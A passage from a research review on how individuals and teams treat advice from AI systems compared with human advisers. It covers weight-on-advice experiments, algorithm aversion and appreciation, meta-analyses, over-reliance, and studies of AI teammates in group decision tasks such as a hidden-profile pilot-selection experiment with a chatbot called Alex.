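If this is close to zero, either the information was useless or the decisions already reflected it. If it is large, people could have made better decisions by using the information.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to existing data from people judging whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the value of all the available information, and the decisions people made alone contained about 15 per cent. When people saw the AI's predictions before deciding, the figure rose only to 30 per cent, so the AI influenced them but they still missed much of the information in its predictions. These people worked as individuals and received a numerical prediction, whereas Alex could list its facts separately from its recommendation, which should have made it easier to use one without the other.

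It is not clear whether the partial-knowledge teams rejected Alex's information, though they did discuss it. Zercher and colleagues infer from the final choices that the teams relied less on Alex's knowledge, but a team could have chosen wrongly because its members disbelieved the facts, believed them but considered them unimportant, or never added them to the facts in their own profiles. The researchers did not ask participants how credible or important they found each fact. Mojzisch and others collected such ratings for facts from human group members, and the same method would work for facts from a chatbot.

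Some caution towards Alex was reasonable, since nobody had told the teams how much it knew. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) models this situation and finds that uncertainty about how good an AI's predictions are makes it much harder to find a rule for using them that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring the AI. The partial-knowledge teams could safely ignore Alex's recommendation, but they would have lost their best evidence for Gamma if they had also ignored the facts that came with it.

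### The missing human comparison

None of these results shows that teams treat an AI's advice differently from a person's. The closest evidence is how much teams discussed the eight unshared facts in profile Z. The discussion score was 0.34 in the control teams, where a human held these facts, and 1.01 in the partial-knowledge teams, where Alex held them. Teams therefore appear to have discussed the same facts about three times as much when they came from an AI.

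Team size accounts for part of this difference, because the researchers divided these scores by the number of humans too. The totals per team are 1.02 and 2.02, so the threefold difference becomes twofold. Dividing is fair only if talk about unshared information grows in proportion to the number of people. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study of groups of three to six, cites earlier research suggesting that larger groups talk for longer and cover more of the shared information, but not necessarily more of the unshared information. The totals per team are therefore the fairer comparison.

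Memory could explain the rest. Control participants could list only about 40 per cent of the facts they had read, while Alex could list all of its facts whenever someone asked. If people were equally likely to discuss any available fact, regardless of source, this alone could produce up to a 2.5-fold difference. The real effect is probably smaller, because conversation helps people remember more, but there is still little need to assume a special reaction to AI. Alex's answers also stayed on the screen, and reading them aloud counted as discussion.

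The comparison also measures the wrong behaviour, because people who talk about a fact may be accepting it, doubting it or just reading it out. A high score could therefore reflect either more or less trust in an AI than in a person.

Groups can neglect information that only one member has, even when no AI is involved. Silicon Canals, a news site, describes an experiment by Phlegar, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) in which 370 three-person teams chose a pilot by typing in a chatroom. Two members had chatted for five minutes before the third joined, and one of the three held the extra facts that identified the best candidate. When an original member held them, 28.7 per cent of teams chose correctly, compared with 15 per cent when the newcomer did. All the members were human and typed their messages, so neither AI nor written chat can explain the gap. Alex was also an outsider in some ways,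 and a human in the same position might have had just as much trouble.

A proper test would put a person in Alex's place, in another room with profile Z on paper. This person would answer only when the team typed a question, and would make the same recommendation as Alex. Researchers could then count advice-seeking, questioning and rejection in the same way for the person and Alex. If they also varied whether teams believed the adviser was an AI, they could separate the effect of that belief from the effect of how a chatbot writes.

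Experiments on other tasks have tried each half of this design. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) randomly assigned members of three-person groups to positions labelled human or AI, and analysed data from 2,234 people. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) randomly paired people with a human or an AI to create advertisements and did not reveal which it was until afterwards. It also asked participants whether they had believed their partner was an AI, which is necessary because people may guess.

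Zercher and colleagues could start with their existing data. They filmed 23 control discussions, so a coder could count how often the other members asked the person with profile Z which candidate they preferred, and how often they doubted that person's facts. The researchers also know which candidate that person favoured beforehand, so they could calculate how often the team chose a different one. The comparison with the AI would be imperfect, because humans volunteer their opinions and some of those with profile Z may have favoured Gamma, which the partial-knowledge AI never did.

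## Do individuals treat AI advice differently from human advice?

Zercher and colleagues compared two chatbots, so evidence that people treat AI and human advice differently has to come from other studies. Most of it comes from experiments on individuals, in which the experimenter gives one person advice and varies whether that person believes it came from an AI or a human.

### Judge-advisor experiments and weight on advice

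In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. Researchers usually report the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ana guesses that the Harbour seats 200 people. An adviser says 300, and she changes her guess to 240. She has moved 40 of the 100 seats between her first guess and the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it exactly. If her first guess had been 300, the weight would be undefined, because there would be no gap between her guess and the advice.

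The best weight depends on how accurate the two sources are. If Ana's errors and the adviser's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

*w* = *V*(Ana) ÷ (*V*(Ana) + *V*(adviser)),

where *V* is the variance of each one's errors. Two equally accurate people should therefore give each other's estimates a weight of 0.5. If the advice is the average of 314 people who are each as accurate as Ana, its variance is 314 times smaller than hers and the best weight is 314/315. She should drop her own guess almost entirely.

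People usually move less than this. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. Participants moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37 per cent towards those described neutrally and 48 per cent towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. Information about the adviser's quality was the only feature that independently predicted how far participants moved. This matters for the two versions of Alex because people can respond to how much an adviser seems to know without caring whether it is a machine.

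### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known finding about machine advice is that people trust it less after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, which were either their own or another participant's. Some participants first saw how well the model, the human or both had performed, and others saw no results. Those who had seen the model's performance were less willing to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

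This work does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, though later writers often cite it as proof that they do. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. They reran that condition with a task from the original study, in which people estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the model, but only 66 per cent did when the alternative was their own, so part of what looks like distrust of machines is confidence in one's own judgement.

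Logg and colleagues also ran judge-advisor experiments in which everyone received the same numbers and only the description of the source differed.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "human" advice | Weight on "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive one person will find another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

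They called this pattern algorithm appreciation. On average, the 119 researchers who predicted the result of the attraction experiment wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34. The ideal weights were 0.5 for the person and close to 1 for the algorithm, so participants fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

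Logg and colleagues found that expertise changed how people weighed advice. They gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 online workers. The online workers gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. If the professionals had received only algorithmic advice, their reluctance to take any advice would have looked like algorithm aversion.

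The two findings are compatible because one concerns advisers that people have seen fail and the other concerns advisers with no visible record. Teams working with Alex were between these cases, since they got no feedback but could suspect an error when Alex's recommendation conflicted with their own facts. If algorithm aversion applies, such a conflict would damage trust in a chatbot more than trust in a person. Testing this would require a comparison with a human adviser.

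### The recent meta-analyses

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), the largest of the recent syntheses, covers 442 results from 163 studies and 82,078 people. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans when two conditions hold: they think the AI is more capable, and they see no need for personal treatment. The average preference was 0.27 standard deviations for AI when both held, and 0.50 for humans when either didn't. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where AI has the advantage.

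The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The table shows the results excluding eight outliers. Positive numbers favour AI, and the last column gives the range that should contain a new study's effect 80 per cent of the time.

| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Average preference | 80% range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
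| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The ranges are wide enough that, even in the conditions that favour AI, roughly one new study in five would be expected to find a preference for humans. The two ratings also came from coders who judged each study's setting afterwards, so they may not match what the participants thought. Logg and colleagues' attraction task is hard to reconcile with the framework, because romantic taste is very personal and people still gave the algorithm more weight. The framework also makes no clear prediction about choosing a pilot, which a team could see as either counting good and bad facts or judging a person.

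The articles in this meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they barely overlap with public use of chatbots based on large language models. Its results are a guide to how people react to algorithms and robots. Applying them to a conversational system like Alex requires assuming that the same two considerations still matter.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) included only studies in which one person interacted with one partner, and the human and artificial partners performed equally well. Across 146 studies, people rated the artificial partners as less competent and less likeable, but did not trust them significantly less. The evidence for no difference in trust was strong for behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, but ambiguous for trust ratings. These ratings also varied a lot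 between studies, so the average may hide real differences in both directions.

Whether people treat AI advice differently also depends on what researchers ask them to do with it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated its content. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally. *AI aversion or appreciation?* similarly reports that appreciation of AI is stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

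Logg and colleagues found appreciation in behaviour, so this distinction does not settle the matter. Studies also differ in whether they ask people to choose a source or revise an estimate. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) examines a conflict between two areas of forecasting research over how feedback affects people's preferences. Researchers in one area had asked people to choose between forecasts, while those in the other had given people advice and measured how far they revised their estimates. The conflict disappeared when the study used the choice method in both areas.

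The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that people trust AI more or less than humans. The most consistent influence on trust is how good people expect the AI to be at the task. An experiment by Vodrahalli and others shows where in the process that expectation matters.

### Using advice and weighting it

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with more than 1,100 online workers. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as whether a painting was Baroque or Renaissance, by moving a slider to show how sure they were. They then received advice and could adjust the slider. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but half the participants believed it came from an AI. The researchers told both groups that their adviser was 80 per cent accurate.

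They counted advice as used if the participant moved the slider by at least 3.5 per cent of its length. They also asked whether an AI or an average person would do better at the task.

| Task | Expected to do better | Used "human" advice | Used "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Identify a city from a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Guess a person's income bracket | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
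| Recognise sarcasm | Humans | 39.8% | 34.0% |

On each task, people used the advice more often when it came from the source they expected to do better. Among those who changed their answers, there was no significant difference in how much weight they gave to AI and human advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose an activation-integration model, in which people first decide whether to use the advice (activation) and then how much to change their answer (integration). In this model, the source affects only the first step.

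Their statistical model supports this. A belief one standard deviation more favourable to the adviser's type raised the odds of using the advice by about 28 per cent, but had no detectable effect on how far people then moved towards it. Results from the UK were similar, but in Asia the effect on use was smaller and not statistically clear.

The role of belief is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the painting task and described the advisers as 65 or 95 per cent accurate, the link between belief and use disappeared at 65 per cent and reversed at 95 per cent. In another experiment, 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy skin lesions used AI advice 29.7 per cent of the time and human advice 29.8 per cent. More experienced dermatologists used advice less often, which fits what Logg and colleagues found among security professionals. But the sample was small,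 and the human adviser was a stranger, whereas dermatologists normally consult colleagues they know.

The model matters because an average weight mixes two behaviours:

average weight = share of people who use the advice × average weight among those who use it

The average is 0.30 whether half the participants ignore the advice and the other half move 60 per cent of the way towards it, or everyone moves 30 per cent of the way. A researcher who reports only the average therefore cannot tell whether many people dismiss the advice or everyone considers it but discounts it. An organisation that wanted people to use its AI more would need to persuade them to consider the AI's advice in the first case, and to show that the advice deserves more weight in the second.

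The same problem is harder when teams choose a pilot, because they cannot move 30 per cent of the way towards a candidate. Suppose a team's own facts put Gamma two points ahead of Beta. Alex recommends Beta, and the team counts that as one point in Beta's favour. The team still chooses Gamma, so the researchers record a rejection, even though the team gave the advice some weight. Another team might ignore Alex completely and produce the same record. Asking members to rate all four candidates before and after hearing the recommendation would distinguish the two cases.

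People can also leave advice unused without rejecting it. Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments were much less likely to move the slider when the advice agreed with their first answer, and those who were already certain could not move it any further. Some of the participants counted as not using the advice therefore agreed with it. Agreement rates for teams have the opposite problem because they count prior agreement as acceptance.

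### Experiments with language models

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, ran a judge-advisor experiment on a task where one might expect people to be wary of AI. Students in Osaka read 30 news articles and estimated how much of each had been written by a human rather than GPT-2, an older language model. They then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student in the session, and gave a final answer.

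The average weight on advice was 0.592 for the 45 students advised by ChatGPT and 0.326 for the 42 advised by peers. Unlike in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the two groups received different advice, but its average accuracy was almost the same (0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The students did not see these scores, so the difference in weight mostly reflects what they expected of each source or how its estimates looked to them.

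Three more groups took part in 2025. Participants gave a weight of 0.551 to advice from linguistics experts, 0.505 to advice from ChatGPT and 0.322 to advice from students from the earlier sessions. They gave the experts the most weight, presumably because of their title, even though the experts' estimates were slightly less accurate than the others, at 0.692. The experts had no financial incentive to be careful, however. "Human" is also too broad a category for these comparisons, since participants gave ChatGPT's advice much more weight than fellow students' advice and slightly less than experts' advice.

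Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues, Fu and Hanaki found that the source affected both whether people used the advice and how far they then moved. This may be because Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants how accurate the adviser was. Without that information, people have to judge the adviser's quality from its identity, so the source can affect them more. The two experiments also used different kinds of estimates, and Fu and Hanaki's advisers did not all give the same answers, so they do not provide a clean test of the model. Fu and Hanaki also cite a 2025 study by Zheng and others that found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers in numerical estimation.

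People can rely on an AI by accepting its suggestions or by letting it act before they see its answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, most built on models from 2024 and 2025. On some questions, the AI could answer for the team unless the players had muted it, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. On others, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer.

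The players were better at judging suggestions than at deciding when to let the AI act alone. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but only 9 per cent of muting decisions came at the best moment. Most came too late, after the AI had had the chance to lose points. When players muted too early, they did so by about ten questions in a round of 20. Suggestions raised their accuracy from 42.8 to 81.7 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for picking one of the two AI systems at random and 77.6 per cent for always picking whichever one was right. People can compare a suggestion with what they know, but when deciding whether to delegate they have to predict how the AI will do on a question nobody has seen.

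Gor and colleagues had no human advisers to compare with the AI systems, so their results describe reliance on AI without showing source asymmetry.

### Over-reliance on wrong AI advice

Much of this research began from the worry that people ignore good advice from machines. Whether people follow bad advice from machines is equally important for explaining why teams scrutinise an AI. If people in general readily follow bad AI advice, the higher rejection rate in the partial-knowledge condition needs more explanation than it would if people distrusted AI from the start.

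Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy deserves, so a person who follows a usually reliable adviser and is unlucky has not over-relied on it. Fu and Hanaki's figures allow a rough check. Students' first estimates were nearly as accurate as the advice, so if the errors were independent, the best weight for advice from either source was close to 0.5. Students gave ChatGPT somewhat more than that and their peers much less, so by this standard their larger mistake was giving their peers too little weight.

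The extra weight makes people's answers less accurate when the advice is bad. Suppose the Harbour seats 250 people, Ben guesses 240 and an adviser says 340. If Ben gives the advice the average weight that the students gave ChatGPT, he ends at 299 and is wrong by 49 seats. If he gives it the average weight they gave a peer, he ends at 273 and is wrong by 23. Fu and Hanaki found that good advice improved people's answers more when it came from ChatGPT, but when the advice was poor, people were less likely to improve with ChatGPT than with a peer.

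Older experiments also found that people accepted too much advice from machines. Logg and colleagues describe work from the late 1990s by Dijkstra and others, in which participants agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a person. Participants still preferred the system after seeing it make mistakes, contrary to what Dietvorst and colleagues found. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2024 study by Tse and others in which giving people more freedom over the final decision led them to over-rely on an algorithm, even when it performed badly. Letting people make the final decision therefore doesn't guarantee that they will correct the algorithm's mistakes.

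Over-reliance looks rare in the quiz tournament. Gor and colleagues report that players abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right, and missed a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped. (The published version gives 1.5 and 3.7 per cent.) The players were probably less prone to over-reliance because they were experts answering questions in their own field and had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

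The low figure also leaves out the cases in which people depended on the AI most. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in their own. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3 per cent of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4 per cent of these cases, so roughly one in four of the answers they adopted was wrong. The standard measure does not count this as over-reliance, because the players had no correct answer to abandon. Following the AI may still have been their best option, but people who have no view of their own have little to check its answer against.

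Agreement made both mistakes more common. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, players dropped a correct answer more than 10 per cent of the time. When one of the two systems repeated the players' own wrong answer, players failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. People seem to treat agreement as confirmation whether it comes from a machine or a teammate, even though two AI systems may share the same flaws.

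Players also relied on poor signs of quality, tending to choose explanations that contained quotations or were worded like the question. Another language model's rating of whether an explanation showed a grasp of the question was a better guide to whether the answer was correct. Decisions based on the AI systems' stated confidence were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. Checking an AI's answer helps only if people check something connected to its accuracy.

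### Rejecting, seeking and questioning

Researchers have studied rejection, or something close to it, far more than the other two behaviours. Most of the evidence above is about whether people take advice and how much weight they give it. It suggests that people reject AI advice more than human advice when they think humans are better at the task, when they have seen the AI fail or when the alternative is a human expert. They often reject it less when the alternative is an ordinary person. None of these experiments gave the AI one member's share of a group's facts, so they don't show how people would have treated a human with the same profile as Alex.

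There is less evidence on advice-seeking, and most of it concerns which source people pick. Logg and colleagues offered 52 students a choice between an algorithm and another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of 120 articles, reports that people seek advice more from advisers they consider competent and trustworthy, whether human or AI. They want different things from each. In one experiment in the review, people preferred human advisers for recognising the emotion on a face and AI advisers for doing sums.

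*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes a similar division, in which people tend to prefer algorithms for objective, quantitative tasks and humans for subjective, qualitative ones. They prefer combined advice to advice from either alone. This suggests that many people see AI and human advice as complementary, which can't be observed in a study that makes them choose one.

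Zercher and colleagues counted how often team members asked the only AI they had for a recommendation, which is different from choosing between advisers. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* notes that most evidence on algorithm aversion and appreciation comes from one-off decisions. Most research therefore cannot show whether repeated requests reflect trust or doubt.

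Questioning advice appears to be less studied than asking for it or rejecting it. In a standard judge-advisor experiment, participants see the advice as a number on a screen and can't reply to it. Someone who doubts the number can only give it less weight, so doubt and indifference look the same in the data. Logg and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues, and Fu and Hanaki all used this kind of design.

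The quiz tournament comes closest to recording doubt, because a coder watched videos of players discussing the AI's suggestions and noted the reasons they gave for revising an answer. Players cited agreement between AI systems in 54.8 per cent of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0 per cent and the AI's explanation in only 4.4 per cent. On this evidence, people who check an AI's answer mostly compare it with another answer or with what they already know, and rarely examine its reasoning. Zercher and colleagues counted similarly few requests for explanations.

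## Do groups treat an AI teammate differently from a human one?

The advisor in a judge-advisor experiment lacks most of what makes someone a teammate. It supplies a number but has none of the team's information and takes no part in its discussion. Other researchers have put an AI on the team, or told people that one was joining. Some also ran a version in which a person filled the AI's role, and only that comparison can show source asymmetry. The rest compared one AI with another or had no comparison, so their results may describe how people treat any teammate.

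### Stated trust and trusting behaviour

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, compared an AI newcomer with a human in the same job. They asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine being on a five-person team organising an author's book tour. In the scenario, the team's data analyst left and was replaced by Dawn, described as an AI to 59 participants and as a human to the other 68. Both groups read nearly identical profiles of Dawn, which mentioned an award, accurate predictions and praise from colleagues.

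| Average rating (1 to 5) | AI newcomer | Human newcomer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 | 0.011 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 | 0.767 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 | below 0.01 |

Cognitive trust is confidence in a teammate's competence and reliability. Affective trust is faith in a teammate's good intentions, such as believing they would listen to your problems. The pattern makes sense because the profile participants read gave plenty of evidence that Dawn was competent but little that Dawn cared about anyone. But the experiment does not establish that cognitive trust was equal. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about a quarter of a point lower for the AI to a fifth of a point higher, so a gap as large as the one in perceived trustworthiness is still possible.

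Georganta and Ulfert also looked for differences in "trust behaviours". Participants read about two problems facing the team and picked one of three responses to each. For example, when the team had to divide up its tasks, participants could leave it to a supervisor, let each member choose or have the whole team decide. The researchers counted a collective decision as the most trusting response. Participants made similar choices whether Dawn was an AI or a human.

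The measure is too weak to show that people who say they trust an AI less still treat it the same as a human. Nobody worked in a team, and none of the example responses involved relying on Dawn specifically. The average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, which left little room for an AI to score lower than a human. The scores also had no positive correlation with any of the three trust ratings, so they may not have measured trust. Georganta and Ulfert say that the choices reflect intentions and that behaviour should be observed directly.

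In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, the same researchers, Georganta and Ulfert (2024), compared human-AI teams with all-human teams in two experiments. In the experiment with 247 two-member teams, people trusted an AI partner less than a human one because they considered it less trustworthy. Seeing the AI as less similar to themselves did not explain the gap. Cognitive trust was also lower, unlike in the scenario with Dawn, but this result was exploratory. In the experiment with 106 three-member teams, the researchers found no such difference in trust.

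Team size is only one possible reason for the change. The researchers did not randomly assign people to two-member or three-member teams, and there were fewer three-member teams, which made a modest difference harder to detect. The three-member analysis also concerned trust in the team as a whole, so trust in the other human may have made up for doubts about the AI. The partial-knowledge teams in the experiment by Zercher and colleagues had two humans and a chatbot, so the three-member result is the closer parallel. It gives no reason to assume that those teams distrusted Alex just because it was an AI.

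*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Dennis and others found people equally willing to work with AI and human team members. It also cites a 2021 study by McNeese and others in which trust seemed to depend more on the team's performance than on whether a member was a human or a machine.

### Messages, tone and delegation

Ratings of an imaginary or unfamiliar colleague are weak evidence of how people behave once work begins. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had 2,234 people make online advertisements with a partner for 40 minutes. The partner was either another participant or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, as a human partner could, but could not submit a finished ad.

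People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages, or roughly 35 each instead of 22. They also submitted 50 per cent more ads per person, so the number of human messages per ad hardly changed. In the experiment with Alex, teams sent the partial-knowledge AI more messages on average, which may be because they doubted it or because they were getting more work done.

People also sent different kinds of messages to an AI than to a human. Task-related messages, such as facts, instructions and plans, made up about 47 per cent of messages to an AI and 38 per cent of those to a human. Messages that built rapport or expressed feelings made up about 47 per cent with an AI and 57 per cent with a human. People working with the AI gave it instructions, while human partners apologised for delays and negotiated over colours.

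The AI also wrote more than half of the text, 58 per cent on average. The average in human pairs was necessarily 50 per cent, because it included both partners. People with an AI partner made 73 per cent fewer edits than people with a human one. The researchers call this delegation, but the measure can't show whether people handed work over or the AI got to it first. The system prompted the AI to act every ten seconds, and it could insert a whole sentence at once while a human was still typing.

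When participants praised the AI's work, its share of the text in the surrounding minutes rose by 6.6 percentage points, while praise for a human partner's work had no significant effect. People seem to have delegated more to the AI once they saw that it wrote well. This is better evidence of trusting behaviour than anything in the scenario with Dawn, because participants risked losing a bonus if the ads were poor.

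*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the finding on tone. It compared the chats of 37 teams of three students with those of 37 teams in which an AI based on GPT-4 replaced the third student. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by their usefulness for survival, for example after a crash landing on the moon. Students with an AI teammate used more social language. Words related to social processes made up an average of 12.6 per cent of each of their messages, against 9.6 per cent in all-human teams. These students also sent fewer messages, about 17 each instead of 22, but this difference was not significant.

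The two experiments measured different things. Choi and colleagues used a dictionary that counts words referring to social processes in general, so "tell me what you think" can score highly even when the speaker only wants an answer. Ju and Aral had a language model judge the purpose of each whole message. The students also had another human to talk to, whereas participants with an AI partner in the advertising experiment worked only with the AI. The word analysis by Choi and colleagues also appears to treat each message as independent, although every student wrote many, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

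The AI's style may partly explain either result. In the survival task, its messages were about three times as long as the students', more repetitive and more focused on planning. Students might also have talked differently with a long-winded human organiser. *It depends on the timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023) cites an earlier experiment by Winkler and others that compared digital assistants with human facilitators. Groups with the assistant participated more equally and found more creative solutions, but also made more small talk. These experiments suggest that replacing a person with an AI changes how people talk, but that the direction of the change depends on the AI's role and on who else is present.

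### When people do not know that a teammate is an AI

An AI teammate differs from a human one in what people believe about it and in how it behaves. Researchers can separate the two by hiding which teammate is the AI. Any difference in how the group treats it must then come from its behaviour.

Ju and Aral tried to disguise the AI, but 94.5 per cent of people with an AI partner identified it as one. In the human pairs, only 57.4 per cent correctly said that their partner was human. The scoring contributed to both figures, because the researchers counted midpoint answers on the seven-point scale as "AI".

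Because some people guessed wrong, we can compare people who held the same belief about their partner but had different kinds of partner. The table is calculated from the published regression results and shows differences from people who had a human partner but believed they had an AI partner.

| Actual partner | Participant's belief | Difference in messages sent | Difference in task-related share |
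|---|---|---|---|
| Human | AI | – | – |
| Human | Human | +4.7 | −1.7 percentage points |
| AI | Human | +2.4 | +2.9 percentage points |
| AI | AI | +18.6 | +9.3 percentage points |

Participants who mistook a human for an AI sent about five fewer messages than those who guessed correctly, whereas they should have sent more if the belief alone increased messaging. The large increase appears only where the partner was an AI and the participant recognised it. So it is unlikely that people have a fixed way of addressing machines that they adopt whenever they believe a partner is an AI.

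This comparison has weaknesses. Only about one in 18 people with an AI partner took it for a human, so the estimates for that group are imprecise. People's beliefs about their partner also weren't randomly assigned. Those who chatted more had more chances to notice that their partner was an AI, and a human who rarely replied may have seemed like a faulty bot.

The disguise worked much better in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), in which 905 people chatted by text for ten minutes in three-member groups. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI members that posted at irregular intervals, wrote casually and made occasional mistakes. Nobody knew until the end that AI might be involved. When asked, people could barely tell the AI members from the humans, labelling 30.8 per cent of the AI members and 27.6 per cent of the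 humans as AI.

The researchers gave each AI one of two personas. A supportive AI encouraged people and looked for agreement, while a contrarian one questioned assumptions and argued against the emerging consensus. The table shows how groups with two humans and one AI differed from all-human groups, in standard deviations.

| AI persona | Psychological safety | Quality of discussion |
|---|---|---|
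| Supportive | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |
| Contrarian | −0.67 | −0.86 |

People felt less psychological safety, meaning they felt less able to take risks and speak up in the group, with a contrarian AI teammate, even though most had not realized the teammate was an AI. These results held after the researchers controlled for how well each person could detect AI teammates. On a survival-ranking task, people who had worked with one contrarian AI also improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than members of all-human groups did.

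None of this shows that people treat an AI differently from a human who behaves the same way. No one in the all-human groups was told to be supportive or contrarian, so the groups differed both in whether they had an AI teammate and in how that teammate behaved. Hiring actors to play the two personas would separate these effects. The experiment shows that a teammate's behaviour can change a group's mood even when no one knows the teammate is an AI. Alex's surprising facts and wrong recommendation could likewise have made teams more critical.

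### Sharing and using information

Researchers can use hidden profiles to test whether an AI teammate changes how people share facts. Yan and Gurkan gave 47 teams of four a ranking task in which each member had 14 of 25 pieces of information about new energy drinks. During the 15-minute video discussion, a "chatbot" posted three important facts in messages the experimenters had prepared. It began posting at the start in some teams and halfway through in others.

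Teams that had the chatbot from the start averaged 8.2 out of 12, compared with 6.5 for the others. The published test statistics are inconsistent, but recalculating from the averages gives a p-value of about 0.03. Having the chatbot early also seemed to affect how the humans treated one another. They rated their human teammates' information as more valuable (4.2 out of 5, against 3.8), but the timing did not significantly change how they rated the chatbot's information. Yan and Gurkan describe a ripple effect, in which people see the chatbot volunteer a fact and start to volunteer their own.

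In a companion paper, *Chatbot Catalysts*, Gurkan and Yan (2023) analysed what the teams said. Teams with an early chatbot discussed a wider range of information and did more to exchange and combine it. The two papers describe the same design and number of teams, so they probably report one experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

A simpler explanation is that teams with the early chatbot had more time to use three important facts. A human colleague who posted them at the same moments might have had the same effect, and the researchers recommend adding that condition. The experiment also provides little evidence about scrutiny, because the teams could not question the chatbot or ask it for a recommendation. Every fact it posted was in at least one member's information packet, which members kept throughout, so somebody could always confirm it. In that respect the chatbot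 resembled the full-knowledge AI. The experiment did not test the more worrying case of an AI whose facts nobody else on the team has.

Whether people use such facts may depend on how capable they think the AI is. In *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied how receptive people are to an AI newcomer in three respects: changing the team's routines, using the newcomer's knowledge and accepting it socially. In one study, participants watched videos and imagined adding one of eight AI teammates to a team. In the other, laboratory teams worked with an AI that a person was secretly operating. People were more receptive when they saw the AI as warm and competent, and competence was particularly important for using its knowledge and accepting it socially.

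Harris-Watson and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on human colleagues, in which people choosing whom to work with often preferred someone likeable to someone able. This suggests a difference between AI and human newcomers, but their experiments varied only the AI, so the contrast depends on comparing different studies with different measures. The link between perceived competence and using a teammate's knowledge is more useful for the experiment with Alex. If a wrong recommendation made Alex look incompetent, its teammates may also have made less use of its facts about Gamma.

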